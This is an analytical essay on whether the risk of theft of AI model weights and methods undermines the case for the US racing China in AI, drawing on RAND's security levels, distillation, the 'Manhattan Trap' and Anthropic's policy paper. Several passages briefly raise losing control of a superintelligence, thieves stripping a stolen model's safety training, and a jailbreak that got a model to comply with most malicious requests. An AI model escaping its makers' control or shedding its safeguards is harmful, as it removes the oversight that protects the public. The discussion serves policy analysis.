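# Whether the risk of theft undermines the case for racing to stay ahead in AI

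## What is the race for, and what could a rival steal?

The argument for racing in AI is that a democratic country, or a company that takes safety seriously, should build the most capable systems before anyone else and then stay ahead. It is usually made about the rivalry between the United States and China. The lead is measured by how long the rival would need to match the leader's best model. Theft can shorten that time without the rival doing the research, because a trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run it. How much theft weakens the case for racing depends partly on what the leader wanted the lead for.

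### What a lead is for

The most obvious purpose of the race is power over other states. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out the usual case. Authoritarian governments have so far needed people to carry out surveillance and policing, which has limited their reach, and capable AI would remove that limit. A government with the best model could also deploy a new military capability within weeks. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which finds weaknesses in software and chains them together without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to attack American infrastructure.

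People disagree about how large this prize could grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work) would overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that decoys, alternative delivery systems and the impossibility of a realistic test would preserve nuclear deterrence. On either view the advantage is relative, so theft reduces it. The leader keeps its model and whatever defences it has already built, but the rival now has the model too.

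A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. Many researchers worry most about the period of automated AI research, when AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of their successors. A developer six months ahead at that point could stop for four months to test and repair its systems, and still be two months ahead when it started again. A developer with a rival close behind has no time to spare, and Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to adopt safety rules. Theft does the most damage to this reason for racing, because the time for safety work comes entirely from the gap between the leader and its rivals. If a rival copies the model in the month when the leader planned to begin its pause, the leader may have to give up the pause.

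Another aim of the race is influence over rules and markets. Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape how everyone else develops and uses it. But this influence depends only partly on having the best model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the model file for anyone to download. It attributed their spread to cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the best. It compared them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and it worked. A thief would not immediately win the leader's customers, since serving them takes data centres and a good price as well as a good model. But the theft could still damage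 the leader over time if the thief offered something nearly as good for less.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. The objection is strong for competition over markets and rules, which plainly continues, but less convincing to anyone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner does, that the first superintelligence would decide the winner for good.

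### Countries and companies

American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and arguments for racing often switch between the two contests. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, describes how competition had affected safety by 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had earlier sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by then they typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage acknowledges that better procedures explain part of the change.

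Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a situation where each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. A government can get companies in its own country out of this dilemma by binding them all to the same rule at the same time, but no authority can do that for the United States and China.

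"We must race or China will win" and "we must race or a less careful American company will win" are separate claims, and a reason for one may not support the other. If the leading American company pauses, the United States may still be ahead, because the next American company may be ahead of China. But a state that wants to close the national gap can steal from whichever company near the front guards its model worst, which need not be the leader.

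Most of the writing on the subject is American and treats China as the rival, and some of it comes from companies that sell AI models. The same reasoning applies whichever country leads. A Chinese lab that pulled ahead would have reason to fear American intelligence agencies, which carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that other states with strong cyber forces would have their own reasons to attack even if China had already caught up.

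### What a thief could take

An AI company's most valuable asset is the weights of its best model, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND calls them the crown jewels because they contain the result of costly data, methods and compute (the chips and data centres that do the calculating). Estimates that RAND quotes put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and both are old models now. A thief pays none of the training cost, and running a model of this kind cost less than half a cent for about 750 words at the time.

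Getting to the weights can be hard, but copying them is easy. Although the files run to terabytes, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says copying them would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled access". The speed of the connection matters, because one terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second and about three months at a megabit per second. Defenders can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave, and RAND's stricter security levels include hardware that does this.

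Once the file has leaked, the developer can't get it back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Thiergart notes that the new holder can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The original developer can no longer control who uses the model.

The thief still needs compute and the model's architecture, which is the layout that the weights fit into. The architecture is the smaller obstacle, since an expert may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Asking a stolen model a few questions takes little compute, but a government that wants thousands of copies doing research around the clock needs data centres full of advanced chips, and training a successor takes even more. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. Brundage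 expects that compute would be the first constraint on states that are slightly behind the leader and able to steal what they have not built.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a company uses to train better models or run them more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, calls them "insights" and includes everything from model design to tricks for preparing data. They are much harder to protect than weights because the same secret may be in code, a slide deck and several people's heads at once, and someone can reveal a short one in a conversation at a party.

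Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or by nearly a factor of three per year. A rival that stole a full year's progress in methods could therefore get as much out of its chips as if it had almost three times as many. This is an upper bound, because researchers publish some of their methods and rivals discover others themselves.

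A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen method is no use until someone with chips, data and good engineers trains a model with it, but it can then improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models more useful. The distinction is imperfect, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

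A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The second model ends up with its own weights and only part of the first one's ability, so it is loose to describe distillation as reconstructing the weights, as writers sometimes do. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported in September that the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the American agencies for signals intelligence, cyber defence and domestic security, accuse China-based companies of distilling leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to the practice. Distillation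 needs access to a model's answers, so a model that its developer keeps strictly in-house can still be stolen through a break-in but is hardly exposed to distillation.

### How strong a thief? RAND's five levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. The scale has since become the common way to describe security in this debate. The attacker budgets below are for a single operation.

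| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
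| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber forces | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the help of a state |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels offer weaker assurance towards the top of the scale. RAND defines an SL1 system as one that "can likely thwart" amateurs, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the gravest attacks. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

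The same government can launch either an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on how badly it wants the target. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but reserve SL5 operations, the largest kind, for a handful of targets. A company guarding an ordinary commercial model might therefore reasonably plan for SL4. But a model that could automate AI research would be near the top of any rival's list, so the company holding it would have to plan for SL5.

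A company may also protect different assets at different levels, with its weights at SL4, for example, and its secrets at SL2. For weights, SL5 means storage on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is in use. For secrets, SL5 also restricts how employees live. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site.

### The dispute

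One side argues that the risk of theft removes the reason to race, at least for now. If a leader cannot stop a determined state from stealing its work, it is building for its rival as well as for itself, and may lose its lead just when it hoped to use it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that the United States should not let its companies advance the frontier of AI until they can withstand attack by a state.

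The other side accepts that theft is a danger and concludes that the leader must keep its lead and guard it far better. AI Frontiers calls for security work to begin now, so that the United States can keep its advantage as theft attempts grow. Aschenbrenner also wants the laboratories locked down while America continues to race.

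## Why might theft make racing pointless?

The case that Harjas makes for holding back relies on an argument that other authors had been putting together since 2024. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The reason to race is to gain a lead or keep one.
2. A capable state can steal the leader's best model.
3. A rival that has the model has caught up.
4. Racing adds dangers that slower development would avoid.
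5. Therefore racing adds danger and buys no lasting lead.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true as written. But most of the authors defend milder versions, for example that theft is likely or that it would shrink the leader's lead, and these support only a milder conclusion.

### Who argues for which premise

Harjas argues that a state's hackers could easily steal American AI companies' secrets, since cybersecurity startups have broken into these companies within hours (one got into OpenAI in July 2026). The timing of the theft matters most to this argument, because a thief would want the model most once it could automate research, which is also when the leader had planned to use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants America to race, but he also thinks American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the weights, according to *Summary of Situational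 Awareness The Decade Ahead*, a reader's digest of his essay.

A state can do whatever a startup can. But an intruder who controls an employee's account still has to reach the weights and copy out a very large file unnoticed, so the break-ins are better evidence that outer defences are weak than that the weights are easy to steal.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that theft can defeat the purpose of racing even if the thief never catches up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work, and people who want to race for it expect the winner to be able to dominate everyone else. But if AI improves through many small steps, a country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, while it is much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29. A rival that occasionally steals a model could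 therefore prevent the leader from dominating it by staying only a few levels behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the thief must also be good at running and improving what it stole, and that AI may help companies defend themselves. They call none of these points conclusive.

They put more weight on the danger of racing itself. If a race doubles the speed of development, they argue, a more capable system replaces each generation of AI twice as soon, and researchers have half as long to study the old one or use it for safety work. Defenders of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable systems to learn from, so slower development also means slower safety research. These points can both be true, because a slower developer reaches each new system later but has longer with it. That extra time matters more if the risks grow with capability. Racing also encourages secrecy,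 because developers don't want competitors to copy their ideas, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) divides the dangers of a race into being overtaken, going to war and losing control of the AI. It mentions espionage only in passing, as a reason others give for expecting any advantage to be short-lived. Most of its case against racing would stand even if nobody stole a model.

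Theft could also make a race more dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an example from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In it, a foreign power obtains the weights of a leading model, and then there is a sprint to copy the model and scale it up. The story is not evidence, but the mechanism is believable because each country would then know that the other was running the same system.

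### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) contains the fullest version of the argument. Its title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a similar programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want to race and argue that anyone who holds them should fear racing.

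One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it enough military power to defeat any state without it. The gain in power would have to be sudden, since other states could match a gradual one or interfere in time. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects nuclear states from attack. The other assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A government that did not understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it.

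Suppose China is behind and learns that the United States will soon have a system that would put China permanently at its mercy. China could try to keep up by stealing the research and the weights, which would close much of the gap at little expense. Or it could attack the project before it is finished, with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the leader faces a dilemma, because its rivals keep pace if their spying works and have more reason to use force if the leader shuts the spies out.

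A leading AI project probably could not keep rivals from stealing its work. The Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy. Cutting an AI project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would be expensive and might put off the best researchers. Concentrating the work in one guarded place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

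Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader could not race without provoking either response. If rivals have not noticed what is at stake, there is nobody to race against. A leader could try to hide its project, but AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their paper, argues that its power use and the movements of well-known researchers would give it away. A rival might also choose not to respond because it expects to win the race itself, but it must then be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

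The dilemma's claim about theft is more convincing than its claim about war. Spying is cheap, deniable and common, unlike an attack on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over work that looks harmless, and they note that political leaders may treat superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They think the risk of war would be much greater if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Theft might also succeed only partly. A rival might get half of what it needs, or fail for a year and then succeed, and in either case the leader would keep a smaller lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves write only that theft would cancel "some of the lead".

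A leader that avoided both theft and missile attack would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to defeat any army would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else if they lost control of it, and the sudden improvement that would make it decisive would also leave the least time to work out how to control it. If a copy were stolen, a second government could lose control of it too. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overpower the rest of their own government as easily as a foreign one, so a race meant to protect democracy could end up threatening it.

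Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents countries with a trust dilemma, because the dangers are so great that each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. People who expect countries to race anyway usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma like the one among AI companies, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's illustrative scores, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by matching the other, whether the other holds back (10 against 2) or races (1 against 0). With these scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections to verify an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

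The result depends mostly on the score of 2 for racing alone, which is based on the assumption that a country with the only superintelligence would be much worse off than if nobody had one. A government that expected to control the system and survive its rival's response might give that outcome a 12, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. An early objection to the paper was much the same: the people of both countries may be better off with mutual restraint, while a state, as a state, still prefers to be the only one that defects. Companies competing for profit could also push their governments to race.

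In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. A government that cares only about national survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement with China would change that decision if it reduced the 20% risk to below 10%. A serious risk that China would steal the finished system and lose control of it might also change the decision, because that risk is added to the original 10%.

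Katzke and Futerman expect such an agreement to be easier than most arms control because a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work, but this is doubtful. Commercial models become more capable with each generation, and an ordinary project may become a superintelligence project without any visible change. A government could also hide a data centre in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

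### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who want to race what the United States would do after beating China to AGI by a year or two. Other countries would then know that AGI is possible and have a growing idea of how to build it, and they could borrow, steal or imitate the first one. In this scenario, China declares a national emergency and sets out to have its own AGI within a year.

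The winner could use its one-year lead to disable China's AI programme by hacking it, or get approval for air strikes on it. It could share or license the technology in return for China's cooperation. Or it could do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, suspects that governments would choose an easy stopgap over the drastic options, and that the lead would then run out. Asking the new AI for a better plan wouldn't help if the only plans that would work are ones the government has already refused to carry out.

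The United States was in this position from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with an atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could catch up. Gwern calls this a viable way to keep the monopoly in theory, but says it was never going to happen. The United States found no other way to keep its monopoly before it ended.

Even if nobody could steal anything, the leader would still have to decide how to use a year's lead, since rivals can also catch up through their own work. Theft makes that decision more urgent by shortening the lead. Better security would lengthen the lead but would not settle how to use it.

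Defenders of racing answer that the leader can use the time to work on safety. But a leader that spends its year making its own system safe has done nothing about China's. For the year to be worth much after it ends, the leader would have to produce something that outlasts the lead: a way of controlling AI that China also adopts, a treaty, or defences that still work against an equally capable rival. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development can also reply that a year's lead might grow. A thief who stole the leader's automated researcher would get the same acceleration, though, if it had the chips.

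In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that people who call for a lead should have to say which capabilities they mean, how large the lead must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are fair demands, because how much theft matters depends on the answers. A leader that needs one month to repair its own software may be able to finish before a thief can use the model, but one that needs a permanent advantage has to prevent every theft indefinitely.

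### Never race, wait, or expect less

Writers who take theft seriously recommend quite different things, and it is easy to run them together.

| Conclusion | What it needs | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not race, however good your security | Racing is too dangerous even for a leader that can protect its model | Katzke and Futerman; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum; Rendall and colleagues |
| Do not race until you are secure | Theft would take most of the lead, and the leader can afford to wait | Harjas |
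| Expect less from racing | Theft is possible and would cost some of the lead | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, as one part of their case |

The risk of theft is not enough on its own to establish that a country should never race, because a leader might one day be able to prevent theft. People who oppose racing altogether rely mostly on the dangers of war, loss of control and concentration of power, which would remain even if the weights were secure. Katzke and Futerman try to make theft relevant again by arguing that a leader with perfect security invites an attack, but that is the less certain half of their dilemma.

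The advice to wait fits the premises better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument before Harjas did, in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a reply to Aschenbrenner. He called speeding up the best models a mistake and said security would have to improve first, so that America "didn't fully hand everything over". Electricity supply would also have to change, so he did not think good security alone would be enough.

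This advice tends to leave out the risks of waiting. A company that stops training while its security is poor can still lose its existing models and methods to theft, and its rivals keep working. If it is six months ahead, it has about six months to become secure before it falls behind, or less if someone steals its work during that time. If "secure" means SL5, which RAND thought out of reach in 2024, the company could end up never resuming training.

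The claim that theft lowers the expected benefits of racing needs the least support. Suppose there is an even chance of a theft that would halve the lead. The leader can then expect to keep three-quarters of its lead on average, which may well still be worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that theft and the other obstacles to domination should "modestly lower" the expected benefits of racing. A modest reduction can still change the decision for someone who thought racing only just worth the danger. The average can mislead, however, when the leader needs a particular amount of time. If a company has a six-month lead and needs four months for safety work, its average lead of four and a half months is long enough, but there is an even chance that it will have only three.

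The premises these authors defend clearly support expecting less from racing. They support waiting only if a theft is very likely and would erase most of the lead, and if the leader can learn to prevent it before its rivals catch up.

### A rival that can get there unaided

The argument so far doesn't address what happens if the leader holds back, which is its biggest weakness. Suppose China could build the same system without stealing anything. An American leader that races and has its model stolen ends up level with China, while one that holds back ends up behind. Anyone who mainly fears a Chinese lead will prefer to be level, so they have a reason to race even if theft is certain. The weak premise is the first one, that a lead is the only reason to race, because a country may also race to avoid falling behind.

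Some critics of the race concede much of this. Bauschard agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and thinks democracies need enough AI to deter an attack. Deterrence requires less than being first, and a tie might be enough. Katzke and Futerman accept that in a trust dilemma the best response to a rival that races is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

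They answer that no country is in that position. A country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, partly by convincing them that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many developers published their weights. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That is some evidence of the Chinese government's intentions, but intentions can change faster than a leading country can rebuild a lost lead. Chinese companies might also develop very capable AI by improving their products, even if their government never decides to race.

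The case for racing therefore depends largely on how much a rival's progress relies on the leader's. If Chinese companies advance mainly by stealing, distilling and imitating American models, then every American advance also moves China forward, and an American pause would slow both countries down. If they advance mainly through their own research, a pause would give them the lead. Pausing makes the most sense against a rival with excellent spies and plenty of chips but little research of its own. China fits that description only partly, because it has capable spies but also strong AI researchers, and it has trouble getting the best chips.

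## Why do others conclude that the leader must race behind stronger security?

People who want the leader to race accept much of what the critics say about theft. But they expect the rival to overtake any leader that stops, and they think finishing second to an authoritarian government would be worse than the dangers of racing. They therefore see theft as a problem to fix, and conclude that the leader should keep building while making its work far harder to steal.

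### Aschenbrenner: lock down the labs and keep going

In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that stealing GPT-4 in 2024 would have done China little good without the methods behind it, but that stealing a model that can do AI research would help it much more. He worries most about a theft just before an "intelligence explosion", in which automated AI research keeps speeding itself up. China could immediately use the stolen model to develop a successor, even if its own labs had been far behind. Both countries would then rush through the most dangerous stage at the same time.

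Aschenbrenner argues that work on protecting the weights has to begin years before they become this valuable, because he expects it to need new hardware, redesigned data centres and several rounds of trial and error. A leader that reached the threshold unprepared could either press on and hand the model to China, or wait for its security to catch up and risk losing the lead. The critics describe nearly the same dilemma. Aschenbrenner argues from it that a crash programme should start immediately, but he doesn't say which option he would choose if the programme finished too late.

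He considers algorithmic secrets even more urgent, because companies are already inventing the methods that future models will use. Better methods usually bring about a threefold gain each year, so two years of unpublished progress are worth a tenfold increase in chips, and four years a hundredfold increase. He estimates that American export controls make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel their effect. He also expected developers to run short of fresh text to train on. More chips would then help little without a new method, and a rival that failed to steal or discover it would be stuck.

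Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy has worked before. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. The German bomb project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. But the American project later lost key information to Soviet spies, and it is much harder to keep a result from a rival who is looking for it than from one who isn't.

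Aschenbrenner gives two replies to people who think America would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, because it is faster in other ways. The first is that China might outbuild America, since in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and might also be less cautious. The second is that a narrow lead isn't enough. Situational Awareness says a six-month delay for safety may be necessary, and a leader only two months ahead could not take one without losing its lead. So a theft that leaves America barely ahead is nearly as bad for safety as one that puts it behind.

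He also thinks a lead of mere months could decide a war, so a two-year American lead would be dangerous because China would see defeat approaching. He concedes that each side would be tempted to disable the other's data centres. His remedy is to offer China a deal once America is clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its spread.

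### Who pays for security, and who provides it?

Strict security slows research, and Aschenbrenner explains why companies avoid it even if the country would gain. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its American competitors. If they all accept it, none loses ground to the others, and America keeps 90% of its speed as an advantage over China, whereas it would keep no advantage if everything were stolen.

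The comparison of 90% with nothing assumes that thieves would otherwise take every advance and that security would stop all theft. Suppose instead that thieves would take half of each year's advances. Security that slows the leader by 10% is then worthwhile only if it cuts the thieves' share to below about 44%, because nine-tenths of the remaining 56% is about the 50% that the leader would have kept anyway. That is still a modest requirement, so Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds, provided that the measures work and slow the leader no more than he supposes.

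Aschenbrenner doesn't think companies could protect model weights alone. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if this were its top priority, and that reducing the chance to below 10% would require something like a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks, guard data centres like military bases and draw on what its intelligence agencies know about foreign attackers. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls security alone a sufficient reason for the state to step in. He adds that elected governments should control a technology with such military power, and that somebody has to be able to make rival companies slow down together.

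Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. He both recommends and predicts that the government will take over AI development, with a project under way by 2027 or 2028. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) described AI development as mainly private and lightly supervised, and private companies remained in charge in late 2026, although his deadline has not yet passed.

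Aschenbrenner has personal and financial reasons to care about this debate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts that OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### Gladstone AI: no lead until the labs are secure

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI and national security firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than a hundred people, including former special-forces operators, intelligence officers and AI researchers, about what it would take to protect a government-backed superintelligence project. Their report says Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab already, a stronger claim than Aschenbrenner's.

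Some of the evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Most of it comes from people Harris and Harris do not name. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights, and said managers left both unfixed for months. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience thought all the labs were severely compromised.

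This is good evidence that the labs were easy to steal from, but much weaker evidence about what anyone took. Harris and Harris identify no stolen model. They advise readers to assume that China knows all of the American labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its leading companies, but admit that they have no specific information about which companies those are. They also blacked out many passages and offer to brief officials on them in person, so their firm stands to gain if the government takes an interest.

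If they are right about the penetration, America has no real lead to defend. Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies are not allowed to, so an advance in a private lab might reach the Chinese military before the American one. Several former NSA officers and other specialists told them they expected China, by default, to wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy the work, and then quietly sabotage the company's training run. The engineers would think they had a stubborn bug while Chinese companies finished building superintelligence.

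Harris and Harris therefore want the United States to delay China's progress first, then secure American research, and only then advance towards superintelligence. Taken literally, this is close to Harjas's advice to wait until the labs are secure, but Harris and Harris also want speed. They write that falling behind because of clumsy security procedures would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft, and they want the government to pay for tools that make secure work less of a burden. Security and speed are hardest to reconcile in staffing. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals, whom the Chinese state can pressure by threatening relatives at home. If the labs excluded everyone under such pressure, they would be safer but would lose some of their best people.

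Their most distinctive proposal is to combine defence with deterrence, because saboteurs can get round defences. A former special-forces operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Its owner could then stop work and let China pull ahead, or move to a less secure building where the weights would be easier to steal.

On *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris explained that with deterrence, the defender doesn't have to stop every attack. It has to ensure that a successful attack requires an operation large enough for American intelligence to notice, and then threaten retaliation. A defender might be unable to stop a cruise missile, for example, but everyone would know who had fired it. Harris and his brother also want American agencies to disrupt Chinese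 AI projects from the beginning, and they accept that this could escalate.

Deterrence works better against sabotage than against theft. A wrecked data centre is obvious, but a victim may never notice that a file was copied, because the original is still there. Retaliation also can't take the copy back. A government that believed one theft would decide the race might accept the punishment.

The brothers say they are neutral on whether America should launch a superintelligence project, but that the country needs most of the security measures either way. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, read their report as a warning. He thought protecting such a project would take so much repair, surveillance and concentrated power that he would rather try to rebuild trust with China.

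### Anthropic: chips, distillation and exports

Anthropic wants a lead for similar reasons but worries about different threats to it. In its May 2026 paper on 2028, it said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and argued that the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites projected that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a durable advantage in AI, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and the resulting models can help build their successors.

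In its account, Chinese labs have stayed close by obtaining American chips despite the export controls and by distilling American models. Its three proposals follow from this:

1. Tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop smuggling and the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres.
2. Punish distillation, make clear in law that it is illegal, and help American labs share information about it.
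3. Promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

Anthropic claims that a close race makes AI less safe, and supports this with evidence about Chinese labs. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When government testers used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a close race makes labs less careful. Brundage's evidence on shrinking test periods is more relevant, but it mostly concerns competition among American companies. A two-year lead over China would leave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close to one another as before.

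The paper doesn't address the theft of weights. It calls distillation industrial espionage and predicts that advanced AI will help democracies protect their networks and intellectual property, but it proposes no way to keep a spy or a disloyal employee from copying a model. Anthropic has raised the subject elsewhere. Clark (2025), one of the company's founders, told Congress that adversaries might acquire advanced models and asked for export restrictions on certain weights. Such restrictions would keep a company from sending its weights abroad but wouldn't stop a thief. Anthropic usually puts chips first. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that America could control. In July 2026 the company was still pressing for tighter chip controls and blaming distillation for the narrowing gap, as Seth reported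 in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

The omission matters because a single successful theft could immediately end a 24-month lead in models. A thief with few chips could make only limited use of a stolen model, which partly answers this concern, but Anthropic's paper never makes this argument.

All three proposals would also benefit Anthropic's business. They would hold back its Chinese competitors, protect its product from imitation and win it foreign customers, while a demand for security that could withstand state attackers would cost it money and slow it down. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and Anthropic has also given up some revenue on security grounds by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based.

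### Is it the only viable strategy?

Advocates of a guarded race often present it as the only choice. In Situational Awareness, a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies is the main and "perhaps the only" hope. Harris and Harris write that America can succeed only by establishing and keeping a substantial lead. This is a much bigger claim than that a guarded race is better than an unguarded one, which hardly anyone would dispute. At least three things must be true for it to hold:

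1. The rival will build dangerously capable AI whether or not the leader races.
2. The leader can secure its work before it has a model that would decide the contest.
3. No agreement to slow down on both sides is available.

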